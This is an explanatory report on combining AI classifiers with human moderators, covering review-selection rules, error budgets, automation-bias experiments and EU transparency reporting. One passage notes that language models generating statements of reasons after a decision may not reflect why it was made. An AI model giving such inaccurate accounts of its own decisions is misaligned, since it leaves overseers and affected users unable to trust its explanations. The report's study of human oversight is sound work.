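CoToMoD, an early benchmark for comparing these rules, came from Google Research and Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). The benchmark trains classifiers on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and tests them on about a million comments from news sites. About 10% of the Wikipedia comments were toxic, compared with 2.5% of the news comments.

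The researchers measured the accuracy of the model and a simulated moderator together:

accuracy with review = accuracy without review + share reviewed × review efficiency

Review efficiency is the share of reviewed items that the model would have got wrong. In the forum example, the model classifies 6 of the 10 posts correctly, and two of the three posts closest to 0.50 are mistakes. Sending those three to a reviewer therefore raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.60 + 0.30 × 2/3 = 0.80. Sending the three highest-scoring posts instead gives a review efficiency of zero and leaves accuracy at 0.60.

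Accuracy can be misleading when violations are rare. A program that never flagged a news comment would have been about 97.5% accurate, while the classifiers with standard training were 96–97% accurate. The researchers therefore preferred a collaborative version of AUROC, which is calculated across every threshold, with the simulated moderator correcting the same reviewed comments each time.

The study compared two rules for choosing which comments to send to review, with the share reviewed ranging from 0.1% to 20%. One rule chose the comments with the highest toxicity scores, and the other chose those with the highest uncertainty, p × (1 − p), which is greatest at a score of 0.5. Choosing by uncertainty gave a higher collaborative AUROC for every type of model and every share of comments. On the Wikipedia comments, switching from toxicity to uncertainty helped more than any change to the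 model, raising AUROC by about 0.01 and the area under the precision-recall curve by about 0.05.

The results for plain accuracy were more mixed. On the Wikipedia comments, choosing by toxicity score worked better once more than about 10% of comments were reviewed. On the news comments, with standard training, it caught more of the model's mistakes once about 2% were reviewed. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest that this is because the classifiers made more false alarms than misses, so a moderator working down from the highest scores eventually finds many of them. A platform uses one threshold at a time, so this crossover could matter more to it than an average over all thresholds.

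The two rules also correct different mistakes. A moderator who reads only high-scoring comments can restore harmless ones but can't find a toxic comment that the model scored low. Choosing by uncertainty corrects the two kinds of mistake more evenly, though it still misses toxic comments that the model confidently scored near zero. Hu left people the half of the decisions that the model was least confident about, and found that the benefit varied between models.

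*TAR on Social Media* (2021) tested a different method, one that lawyers use to search large collections of documents for evidence. Reviewers read the items a model ranks highest, and the model learns from their decisions as they go. On two public moderation datasets, this cost substantially less than reading items in no particular order.

### Error budgets and the share left for people

A platform can limit the share of violations among the items it publishes automatically, instead of setting the number of reviews. Messoudi and Mansar tested limits from 5% to 50% with nine models and six datasets, covering moderation, attacks on AI systems and document search. No people took part, and the software had to take one of two actions on every item, such as allowing or blocking it.

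They compared three ways to choose a threshold:

| Method | How often the result exceeded the budget | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| Use the budget as the threshold, such as 0.05 for 5% | 42% | 73 points |
| Choose a threshold that met the budget on labelled examples | 52% | 9 points |
| Require strong statistical evidence from labelled examples | 8% | 3 points |

Using the budget as the threshold would be safe if the scores were calibrated. With scores from the model Span-01 and a budget of 15%, this method let through 95% of the harmless prompts in the Aegis dataset, but 61% of all the prompts it let through were harmful, compared with 67% if every prompt had been allowed. The method can also be too strict. With Jev's scores on WildGuardMix, it let through only 69% of harmless prompts, while the statistical method let through 97% and still met the budget.

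The statistical method's main drawback is that it often finds no acceptable threshold. At a 5% budget, it found one for only 10 of the 47 combinations of model and dataset, and for none of the models on Aegis.

If a platform sent people everything the software didn't allow, these results would also determine how much people had to review. The published rates for Jev on WildGuardMix imply that at a 15% budget, software could allow about 62% of prompts, leaving 38% for people. At a 5% budget, people would get about 55%. Nearly half of the WildGuardMix prompts were harmful, so the workload on an ordinary forum would be very different.

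A percentage budget can also be meaningless when violations are rare. If 1% of the forum's posts are violations, the forum could publish every post unread and still meet a 5% budget.

### Learning to predict the model's mistakes

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second, much simpler model to predict when a language model's moderation decision would be wrong. It used the language model's answer probabilities and stated confidence. The language model could also answer "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition" instead of yes or no. That distinction is useful for a platform because a senior moderator may be able to settle a case with inconclusive evidence, while an inconclusive definition may call for a clearer policy.

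The team tested nine language models on OpenAI's public test set, a set of 1,500 short videos, or both. For gpt-4o-mini on OpenAI's set, a simple rule based on the gap between the two most likely answers sent 331 of about 900 decisions to people, while the learned rule sent 148. Judging by the published F1 scores, the simple rule caught about 117 of the model's 150 mistakes, and the learned rule caught about 105 with less than half the reviews.

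The paper's cost savings are too large, however. It reports a cost of $127 without review, $132 with the simple rule and $38 with the learned one. But its formula counts the benefit of each caught mistake twice. It leaves out the cost of the mistake, which is correct, and then subtracts that cost again. The team set the cost of a review at 0.64 times the cost of a mistake. Counting each benefit once gives these totals, with a mistake costing 1 unit:

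| Rule | Mistakes missed | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Simple rule | 33 | 331 | 245 |
| Learned rule | 45 | 148 | 140 |

The learned rule still has the lowest total cost, but it saves about 7% compared with no review, not 70%. Reviews cost so much here that they reduce the total only if at least 64% of the reviewed decisions are wrong. About 71% of the decisions reviewed under the learned rule were wrong, compared with 35% under the simple one. If a mistake cost more than about 15 times as much as a review, as a missed threat might, the simple rule would have the lower total cost at these settings because it caught 12 more mistakes.

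The results on videos were mixed. For gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the learned rule cut reviews from 90 to 20, and the paper reports a lower cost. But the rule caught about 8 of 45 mistakes, compared with about 30 for the simple rule. Bachar and colleagues chose how many mistakes each test set contained, and in OpenAI's about one decision in six was wrong. If mistakes are rarer in live traffic, a larger share of the reviews would be unnecessary.

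A method that predicts mistakes better can still result in a review queue with a higher cost. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested this on forecasts of whether the Columbia River would be too warm for salmon. Their learned estimator ranked mistakes slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did, but choosing forecasts for review with the estimator cost 0.57 units a day, compared with 0.42 using confidence.

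### When the reviewer makes mistakes too

Kivlichan's simulated moderator labels every comment correctly, and Bachar's cost formula treats every reviewed mistake as caught. Real moderators get some decisions wrong. If the forum's moderator gives the wrong answer on 15% of posts, the expected costs in the example change:

| Which posts the moderator reads | Cost if always right | Cost if wrong 15% of the time |
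|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Highest scores | 30 | 33.6 |
| Least confident decisions | 24 | 25.2 |
| Highest expected costs | 10 | 13.9 |

Reading the highest-scoring posts is now worse than reading none. The software would have removed the threat in A, but the moderator has a 15% chance of publishing it, which adds 0.15 × 20 = 3 units of expected loss.

Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the items they receive. Yu and colleagues calculated that their reviewer had to be right at least 93% of the time to improve accuracy. In their simulation, a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, and one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. Review can still be worthwhile when it lowers accuracy, if it prevents serious mistakes. Even a reviewer who was right 70% of the time reduced the total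 penalty for errors, because the researchers had counted a missed warm day as 33 times as bad as a false alarm.

The same test applies to content moderation. In Mazzoni and Failla's evaluation on Bluesky posts, Jev was right 87% of the time overall. Since 94% of its high-confidence decisions were right, it must have been right on about 67% of the remaining posts. A moderator who was right on 85% of those would raise overall accuracy to about 92%. For Laya, choosing by confidence would leave the less accurate decisions unreviewed, because its high-confidence decisions were right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for all its decisions.

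A fixed 15% error rate is also too simple, because moderators probably make more mistakes on difficult posts. If the forum's moderator got 40% of the posts closest to 0.50 wrong, reading them would leave an average of 3.2 mistakes instead of 2, and a cost of 27.2, only slightly better than no review. Replays that assume perfect reviewers therefore probably exaggerate the benefit of choosing items by uncertainty, especially where careful people disagree about the answer.

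### What moderators can't learn from their own queue

The share of violations in a review queue depends on how the software fills it, so a moderator who sees violations all day may overestimate how common they are on the platform. In the earlier example of a million messages, violations made up 0.1% of all messages but 8% of the flagged ones.

Changing the queue can change that share even if users behave as before. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* suggests using a language model to filter out harmless items from queues that contain very few violations. Suppose such a filter removes 80% of the false alarms and 5% of the real violations. The moderators now get 2,853 messages, and 30% of them are violations. The total number of violations is unchanged, but moderators might think abuse has almost quadrupled because its share of their queue has. The system also now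 misses 145 violations instead of 100.

The software has a similar problem if it learns from moderators' decisions. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that get human feedback only on the items they send to people. If such a system passes misspelled threats with high confidence, no moderator corrects it, so it gets no feedback that would teach it to send them.

To estimate the miss rate, staff have to read a random sample of unflagged messages. User reports can't replace this, because they include only what somebody noticed and chose to report. The sample may have to be very large. Of the million messages, 989,110 are unflagged and 100 of those are violations, so staff would need to read about 99,000 unflagged messages to expect to find ten violations.

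Finding no violations in a smaller sample doesn't rule out a high miss rate. Reading 2,302 unflagged messages without finding any would be just enough to conclude with 90% confidence that at most 0.1% of unflagged messages are violations. But 0.1% of the 989,110 unflagged messages is 989, which is more than the 900 violations the classifier flagged, so the miss rate could still be as high as 52%.

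The forum can save work by sampling more heavily where it expects to find misses. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged messages score just below the threshold and contain 80 of the 100 missed violations. If staff read a random 2,000 of these, they would find about eight violations, each representing ten in the group. They would still need to read a random sample of the lower-scoring messages to find threats written to evade the classifier.

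## What experiments show about people who are given a score

The simulated moderators in those replays were right at a fixed rate, whatever their screens displayed. A real moderator who sees "Threats, 0.86" beside the brick post may decide differently because of the number. This can lead to two kinds of error. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, so that the reviewer repeats its mistakes. Under-reliance is the tendency to override correct output. Researchers measure both by giving people cases with known answers and varying the advice shown beside each case.

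### Fact-checking with a probability on the screen

The most useful experiment on this question tested fact-checking rather than moderation. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked members of the public whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and showed them a probability that each statement was true. The researchers took the raw number from GPT-4o's next-word probabilities, just as a guard model's score can come from its verdict token, and then calibrated it on labelled statements.

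Participants had good reasons to use the number well. The researchers told them it was calibrated, let them search the web, and showed them the correct answer after each statement. They also paid participants 35 cents for each right answer and gave them a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. The aim was to estimate V(x), the share of answers people get right when the number on the screen is x. The natural comparison is somebody who just follows the number, answering "true" above 0.5 and "false" below it. That person is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.

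| Probability shown | Right answers from copying it | People's right answers, V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% |

People were much more accurate than the AI when it was unsure. But when the AI's score was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have done better by following it. The gains and losses almost cancelled out. People got 73.5% of all statements right, and always following the score would have got 73.3%. Comparing only these averages would miss the difference between easy and hard cases.

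V(x) can also predict how accurate people would be with other displays, if their accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Suppose half of a set of statements have a probability of 0.24 and half have 0.81. People who see the exact numbers should get about 76% right, the average of 73% at 0.24 and 79% at 0.81. People who see only the overall average of 0.53 should get about 63% right. Exact numbers help here because V(x) is lowest in the middle and rises towards both ends.

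The second stage tested such predictions on 2,000 new people, who judged eight statements under each of five designs.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything and see the exact number | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three numbers | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see no number for the statement | 67.3% | 68.9% |
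| Software decides confident cases, people see the exact number on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Software decides confident cases, people see no number for the statement on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |

(The first prediction is simply the accuracy from the first stage, which used the same design. The last two rows include the software's own decisions.)

The predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The largest error was for people who weren't shown a number for each statement. Agarwal and colleagues suggest this is because statements the AI is sure about are also slightly easier for people.

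When people decided every case, showing them the exact number raised accuracy by about 3.5 points. Automating the confident cases raised it by another 2.6 points. After that, showing the number on the remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. A pipeline that already decides its clearest cases automatically may therefore gain very little from displaying a score on the others.

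That conclusion depends on treating every mistake as equally bad. For the forum, publishing a threat is much worse than holding back a harmless joke, so the best division of work there could be quite different. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the same method can use another measure of success, but someone would have to collect the data to estimate a new V(x).

### Why people overruled a confident number

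People may overrule a high-confidence number because they underestimate the AI or because they overestimate themselves. The participants were too sure of themselves. Of the statements they rated definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they rated definitely true, 16% were false.

To separate the two explanations, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight people gave to the AI's number and to their own evidence. They also quote weights from an earlier study of professional radiologists, which Agarwal and Moehring worked on. Each weight multiplies the log-odds from its source. The table applies the weights to an invented case in which the AI gives a statement a probability of 0.80, the person's evidence alone suggests 0.30, and the starting odds are even.

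| | Weight on the AI | Weight on own evidence | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner with independent evidence | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Members of the public | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.44 |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.41 |

An ideal reasoner would accept the AI's judgment, but both the public and the radiologists rejected it. The public did so because they gave far too much weight to their own evidence, even though they gave the AI nearly its proper weight. The radiologists judged their own evidence fairly well but largely ignored the AI.

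In a statistical model of the fact-checkers, removing their overconfidence raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their underuse of the AI's number raised it by only 0.1. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and it assumes that everybody combines evidence in the same way, so the exact split is uncertain, though the difference is large. Telling these people that the AI was reliable would probably have helped little. They might have learned more from a record of the times they were confident but wrong.

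Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals tend to know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the reverse. It isn't obvious which group a moderator resembles. A platform could investigate by having a second person recheck some of the cases in which a moderator confidently overruled the software.

### Less effort when the number looks certain

The same people who overruled confident numbers also put less work into checking them. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the number was 1 than when it was 0.5. Some of that difference could be because the AI gives more confident numbers to easy statements, so it is fairer to compare statements shown with a number to similar ones whose number the researchers had hidden. In that comparison, showing a number above 0.75 cut the time by 7.0 seconds, showing one below 0.25 cut it by 4.4 seconds, and showing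 one in between cut it by only about a second.

The harm from this was small. When the number was below 0.25, the chance that people's own evidence pointed to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points. At other values it hardly changed. But these participants saw the correct answer soon afterwards and lost money when they were careless. A moderator who skims a post with a low score may never find out that it was a threat.

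Reduced effort and under-reliance can therefore happen on the same item. Someone can see a score of 0.9, skip the search that would have settled the matter, and then overrule the score on a hunch.

### When the model improves

Agarwal and colleagues also used V(x) to estimate what would happen with a better model. On its own, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access got 86.4% of the statements right. If people saw its number and decided every statement themselves, accuracy would fall to an estimated 83.0%. With the best division of work between people and the model, people would decide 13.9% of the statements, but accuracy would rise only to 86.7%.

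This projection is based on people who worked with GPT-4o, and people might learn to follow a better model more often. The labels also limit what it can show, because the researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and judged the reference answer wrong or ambiguous in 12. Still, a display that helps people work with a weak model could lead them to worsen the results of a strong one.

### Resistance to accusations

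A violation flag is a kind of accusation, and people seem to treat accusations differently from other predictions. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether short personal stories were true. The stories were about surgery, car accidents and missed work deadlines, and half contained lies. Each came with a verdict from an invented AI lie detector.

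The researchers told one group that the detector was 89% accurate and the other that it was 54% accurate, and set its verdicts to be correct at those rates. Each verdict appeared on a slider that ran from certain lie to certain truth, with five levels of confidence in each direction. Participants answered on an identical slider.

People disagreed with the lie detector much more when it accused someone of lying. On a 100-point scale, they moved "lie" verdicts an average of 19.4 points towards truth, but "truth" verdicts only 5.3 points towards lying. They followed the detector more closely when they were told it was more accurate, but still moved its "lie" verdicts by 17.0 points.

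Loconte and colleagues expected people to stay closer to an accurate detector when it was more confident. Instead, the more confident the verdict, the further people's average answer moved back from it. This is partly arithmetic, because someone who ignored the detector and always left the slider in the middle would be about 5 points from a hesitant verdict and about 45 points from a very confident one.

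A second analysis measured the size of each departure, regardless of direction. For the 89% detector, the size did not vary with confidence. If people had ignored the confidence level, their answers should have been further from the detector's confident verdicts, so they probably gave those verdicts some extra weight. For the 54% detector, departures were larger at the highest confidence level. That may be justified, because people have reason to doubt a very confident verdict from a tool that is barely better than chance.

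The final results are stronger evidence that people relied too little on the detector. The 89% detector separated true stories from false ones with an AUROC of 0.90, while people who could see its verdicts scored 0.76. The other detector scored 0.54 alone, and people who could see its verdicts scored 0.57, a difference that could be due to chance. People who believed they were better than the detector tended to depart from its verdicts more.

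Participants got a fixed payment however well they did, which may have made them less careful. They may also have been reluctant to call a stranger a liar. A moderator could be less reluctant, because they have rules to apply and a duty to protect other users, but could also be more reluctant if the decision would ban somebody's account.

### Doctors and low confidence

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to diagnose breast ultrasound images with help from an AI that was 81% accurate. The clinicians first saw only the AI's diagnosis, and in later rounds they also saw a probability for each possible diagnosis.

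When the highest probability was below 90%, clinicians trusted and agreed with the AI less than they had without a number, and took longer to decide. Their trust and agreement did not rise significantly when it was 90% or more. According to the paper's abstract, high confidence "substantially increased trust", but the paper's table doesn't support that.

This suggests that a low number can make a reviewer slow down, while a high one does little to reassure them. But the experiment can't show that the number caused the slowdown. The AI was probably less sure about blurred or unusual images, which would slow a doctor down anyway. The doctors also always did the round without numbers before the rounds with them, so practice and tiredness could have affected the comparison.

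Rezaeian and colleagues also report that high confidence lowered diagnostic accuracy, which they attribute to over-reliance. But the reported fall is only 1.5 percentage points, and their table lists a much larger fall for low confidence, 8.7 points, as not significant. With 28 participants and such an odd pair of results, the study is poor evidence for automation bias.

### Highlighted words in toxic comments

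The experiments most similar to moderation produced clearer signs of people following bad advice. For *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) recruited 480 online workers. Each worker read 48 Wikipedia comments and guessed what share of people would call each comment toxic, choosing from four equal ranges such as 25% to 50%. The correct answers came from the opinions of 54 other workers.

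The researchers deliberately chose many comments that their model had got wrong. The model put only 37.5% of this set in the right range, compared with 86% of ordinary comments. Workers knew that it was "not entirely reliable". Some saw its prediction, some saw the words it classed as toxic highlighted in red, and some saw both.

| What workers saw | Right answers | Agreed with the model | Rated too mild | Rated too toxic | Seconds per comment |
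|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the comment | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Highlighting | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction and highlighting | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Seeing the model's prediction raised people's agreement with it by about ten points but didn't make them more accurate. They did better on comments the model got right and worse on those it got wrong. Highlighting, which the researchers hoped would expose the model's mistakes, didn't help people spot them. Highlighting every word the model relied on worked no better than highlighting words from a simple list of toxic terms.

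Highlighting alone did change the kind of mistake people made. They underestimated the toxicity of comments more often and overestimated it less often. Carton and colleagues think people concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked the rest. When the model predicted that a comment was harmless, it highlighted little or nothing, and people rarely questioned the lack of highlighting.

On the forum, highlighting "brick" and "windscreen" could save a moderator a second or two, but the most important clue might be an unhighlighted sentence giving Dan's address. The result is old and comes from a weak model, so it is a reason for caution about this type of display, not an estimate of how a current system would perform.

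### One suggested category or several arguments

A moderator usually sees a category as well as a score, and a wrong category can mislead as much as a wrong score. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of presenting a category. They asked 450 people in Germany to report the two illegal posts in a feed of 12 and choose the part of the criminal law that applied.

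A third of the participants had no AI help. Another third saw one highlighted category with a short reason for it. The rest saw arguments for and against several categories, with none selected. In both AI groups, the advice was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

| | One suggested category | Arguments about several |
|---|---|---|
| Right category chosen when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
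| Right category chosen when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the single suggestion was correct, people were quicker and slightly more accurate, although the difference in accuracy could be chance. It misled many more people when it was wrong. The most harmful errors were categories close to the right one, such as incitement for a post that was hate speech. People recovered more easily from suggestions unrelated to the post.

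Taken at face value, these percentages mean that a single suggestion would give more right answers overall only if the AI chose the correct category more than about 86% of the time. In Mazzoni and Failla's test on Facebook's hate-speech policy, even the better model, with past decisions to guide it, chose the right rule for only 54% of violations.

The arguments didn't improve the written reasons that people gave for their reports, and there was no evidence that they made people less likely to ask for a post's removal when the AI had chosen too broad a category. Sekwenz and colleagues studied people who were reporting posts and had several minutes for each one, but a moderator with hundreds of items to get through might stop reading the arguments after the first hour.

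### Deciding in advance when to trust the model

An earlier experiment did not show people a score for each item. It used conditional delegation, in which people decide beforehand which kinds of item they will trust a model to handle. For example, the forum could let its classifier report a post automatically only if the post contains the word "brick" and the classifier labels it a threat. All other posts would go through another process, such as manual review.

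In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) had 240 online workers each write at least ten such keyword rules. Some worked on Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, and others on Reddit comments, which did not. A comparison group wrote ordinary keyword rules that reported every comment containing a chosen word.

On both sites, combining the rules with the model gave higher precision than the model alone. The combination also beat ordinary keyword rules on Wikipedia, but did worse than them on Reddit, where the model was weaker. People can therefore find areas where a model is reliable, but this doesn't help much if the model has few such areas.

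Some participants saw a list of the words the model relied on most. They wrote rules faster but took many of those rules from the list. Automation bias could therefore arise even when nobody sees a score, because people may be using the list to decide where to trust the model.

Lai and colleagues also tried a version of their model in a Reddit community, where it reported comments it classified as toxic. The moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms. This is only an anecdote, but it involved real moderators who could reject the tool altogether.

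### When people follow too much and when too little

Automation bias and under-reliance are easiest to tell apart when a person and a model disagree. Suppose a person answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and a model answers 90% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The model will be right in 79% of their disagreements, so someone who usually overrules it will lose accuracy. The lie-detection study with the 89% detector was close to this situation.

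People can be more accurate than the model on the difficult cases that a pipeline leaves to them. In the earlier Bluesky example, Jev was right on about 67% of its low-confidence posts and the moderator on 85%. Assuming again that their mistakes are independent, the moderator should be right in about three-quarters of their disagreements, and would lose that advantage by always deferring to the model.

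Carton and colleagues also point out that if the model is better than the participants, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy, even a misleading explanation. An experiment can show whether a display helps people judge the advice only if the model makes plenty of mistakes that people could correct. Otherwise, an advertised improvement in "human-AI accuracy" may only mean that people copied a good model more often.

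The experiments suggest when each problem appears. People followed bad advice when they had no firm view, as when guessing other people's opinions, or when a wrong answer was plausible and hard to check, as with German criminal law. They resisted good advice when they felt able to judge for themselves, or when following it meant accusing someone. The tasks also differed in many other ways, so these explanations are likely but not established.

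A moderator could have both problems in one shift. They might accept the suggested label for something unfamiliar, such as a coded extremist slogan, because they have no way to test it. They might also dismiss a correct flag on the brick post because they are sure it is only a joke.

### How far this applies to moderators

Most participants were members of the public who judged between 10 and 48 items, while a moderator may see hundreds a day for months. In the fact-checking study, people who saw the exact number spent an average of 58 seconds per statement when it was shown in their first set of eight, compared with 45 seconds across all sets. They also clicked on the search link less often. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that they were mainly becoming more efficient, but each person judged only 40 statements, so the study can't show what happens after thousands.

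Another major difference is that the fact-checkers learned the right answer within seconds, so they could judge how accurate the AI was and how accurate they were. Moderators usually learn of a mistake only through an appeal or a second check. A moderator who wrongly dismisses a threat may hear nothing more about it, and could become more confident in that kind of decision.

The share of violations was also unrealistic. Half of the stories in the lie-detection study contained lies, and half of the comments in the toxicity study were toxic, compared with about 10% in the collection they came from. About 65% of the fact-checking statements were true. In the earlier example of a million messages, only 8% of the flagged messages were violations, so a moderator who dismissed every flag would be right 92% of the time but catch no violations.

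Reviewers whose queue is mostly false alarms may learn to expect them. If so, the main danger would be that they give too little weight to the few correct flags, even in tasks where laboratory participants were too trusting. The experiments can't show how strong that effect is, because they didn't show participants a long run of mostly false alarms.

How much weight a score deserves also depends on its quality. The fact-checkers knew that their score had been calibrated on the same collection of statements. A moderator's 0.86 may not be calibrated for the forum's posts, so a moderator who gave it less weight than the fact-checkers should have given theirs would be sensibly cautious rather than under-reliant.

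### Number, level, no score, or score afterwards

The evidence for showing an exact number is strongest when people have to decide every case and the number is calibrated. In the fact-checking study, an exact number was clearly better than none, but a score with only three possible values worked as well as one with the full range. Accuracy was 72.5% with three values and 72.3% with the full range, and people took almost exactly the same time.

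That result supports showing a level, but Agarwal and colleagues didn't test colours or words such as "high". To avoid any effect of wording, they displayed the average probability in each of the three groups, which was 0.24, 0.57 or 0.81. The label "medium" alone leaves people to guess the probability, and two moderators may guess very differently. The forum could come closer to the tested design with a message such as "Last month, 8% of posts with scores like this broke the rule", if its staff had checked enough of those posts.

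Hiding the score is a reasonable choice for a queue of difficult cases. It made no measurable difference to the fact-checkers once software had decided the clear cases, and it keeps a wrong prediction from influencing the reviewer, an effect Carton and colleagues observed. The fact-checkers who saw no individual scores still knew what share of the remaining statements were true, so a moderator without scores should probably know how often flags in that queue are correct. The software can still use the hidden score to choose the next post.

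The fourth option is to ask people for a first judgement before showing them the score. Carton and colleagues suggest that this might make people less biased towards the model's prediction, but they didn't test it. It would take more time, because people would have to think carefully about every item before getting any help.

Combining the AI's number with a person's own probability may not raise accuracy much. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that software given both could reach 75.3%, compared with the 74.9% achieved by letting software decide the cases where the AI was confident and people decide the rest. But these people had seen the AI's number before answering, so independent judgements might have improved accuracy more.

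The main advantage of asking moderators for their own judgment first is that a platform could measure how the score affects their decisions. For example, they might judge 1,000 posts for which a senior team has already settled the correct answers, then see the scores and have a chance to change their minds. If they correct 60 mistakes and make 20 new ones, the score is helping, and if those numbers are reversed, it is doing harm. The platform could run this check on a small sample each month and use a faster display for the rest of the queue.

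## What records and a court case from systems in use show

Platforms rarely publish checks of that kind. Outsiders learn about systems in use mostly from legally required reports, occasional studies based on a company's own data, and lawsuits. These sources usually leave out at least one number needed to calculate an error rate.

### What European law makes platforms report

Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a service to send the user a statement of reasons when it removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account. The statement must include the law or rule behind the decision, and whether software detected the content or helped decide what happened to it. Online platforms, except the smaller ones, must also send their statements to the European Commission's public database.

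If the forum operated in the EU and removed the brick post, its database entry would give a category such as violence and record that software had detected the post. The entry would not include the confidence score of 0.86, the severity score, the threshold or the model version. A researcher could count how many removals involved software but couldn't tell how often the software was right, because the database records decisions without independent checks of whether they were correct. Posts that the forum left up without restriction would have no entry.

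Sekwenz and colleagues note that language models now generate some statements of reasons. If a model writes the explanation after the decision, it may not accurately reflect why the decision was made. The same may be true of the analysis that some guard models write before a verdict.

Article 15 requires a yearly report on moderation that includes "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated tools. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break these indicators down by official EU language. The breakdown is useful because a model can make far more mistakes in one language than in another at the same threshold, as the tests in 14 languages showed.

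But the Act doesn't define accuracy or error. For the first table of 100 forum posts, the forum could truthfully report an error rate of 10% (the false-alarm rate), 20% (the miss rate), 33% (the share of flags that were wrong) or 12% (the share of all posts that the classifier got wrong). A reader comparing two platforms' error rates therefore has to check how each platform calculated its rate.

Chatbot companies report under the DSA too. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* accompanies a set of standard templates and has a section on automated tools and safeguards. OpenAI also publishes worldwide counts, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* has these for January to June 2026:

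| What OpenAI counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children | 126,597 |
| Pieces of content in those reports | 126,226 |
| Government requests for user data other than content | 620 |
| Government requests for content | 146 |
| Emergency requests from governments | 28 |

These numbers show how much work the company's systems and staff passed on, but none measures accuracy. The first number could rise because more people uploaded abuse material, because detection improved, or because the software raised more false alarms. To tell these causes apart, a reader would need to know how many reports the center confirmed and how much abuse material OpenAI failed to detect.

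### Why successful appeals aren't an error rate

The DSA also requires platforms to report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. The share of appeals that succeed can be very different from the software's error rate. Suppose the forum's software removes 10,000 posts, and a careful recheck of all of them would find that 1,000 were harmless.

| | Removals | Appeals | Posts that staff restore |
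|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 1,000 | 300 | 240 |
| Real violations | 9,000 | 200 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 250 |

The overturn rate is 50% of appeals, but reversals make up 2.5% of all removals. Neither figure is close to the true share of wrongful removals, which is 10%.

The overturn rate depends on who appeals. If the forum added a one-click appeal button and another 1,000 people used it after posting real violations, staff might reject all of their appeals. The overturn rate would then fall from 50% to 17%, although the software had not improved. Staff also make mistakes: in the table, they reject 60 appeals that should have succeeded, and the statistics would count those removals as correct.

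Appeals also provide little information about misses, because someone who posts a threat has no reason to appeal if it stays up. A sudden rise in successful appeals within one category is still worth investigating, especially after a model update. But to estimate error rates, staff would have to recheck random samples of both removed and unflagged posts.

### Ten comments judged by users, software and moderators

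Company data can show how people and software judge the same live content. *Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) examined ten real comments from the news site AOL, two each for violence, hate speech, sexual explicitness, personal attacks and doxxing (exposing someone's private information).

OpenWeb, the company behind AOL's comment system, supplied the data. Its software had either published each comment immediately or held it for review, and a paid moderator had then made the final decision to approve or block it. In a later survey, 863 registered users made 8,588 decisions about whether to leave up or remove the same comments.

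Users left comments up in 66% of their decisions. The software published seven of the ten comments, and the moderators approved five.

| Pair | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Users and software | 64.7% | 0.19 |
| Users and moderators | 54.3% | 0.09 |
| Software and moderators | 60% | 0.20 |

(The last kappa is a calculation from the decisions on the ten comments.)

Agreement was low for all three pairs. Users agreed more with the software than with the moderators. Of the 863 users, 523 agreed more often with the software and 118 more often with the moderators. Much of this difference comes from how lenient each side was. Users and the software both let most comments through, so they would have agreed about 56% of the time by chance, compared with 50% for users and moderators. That accounts for about six of the ten points between the two agreement figures.

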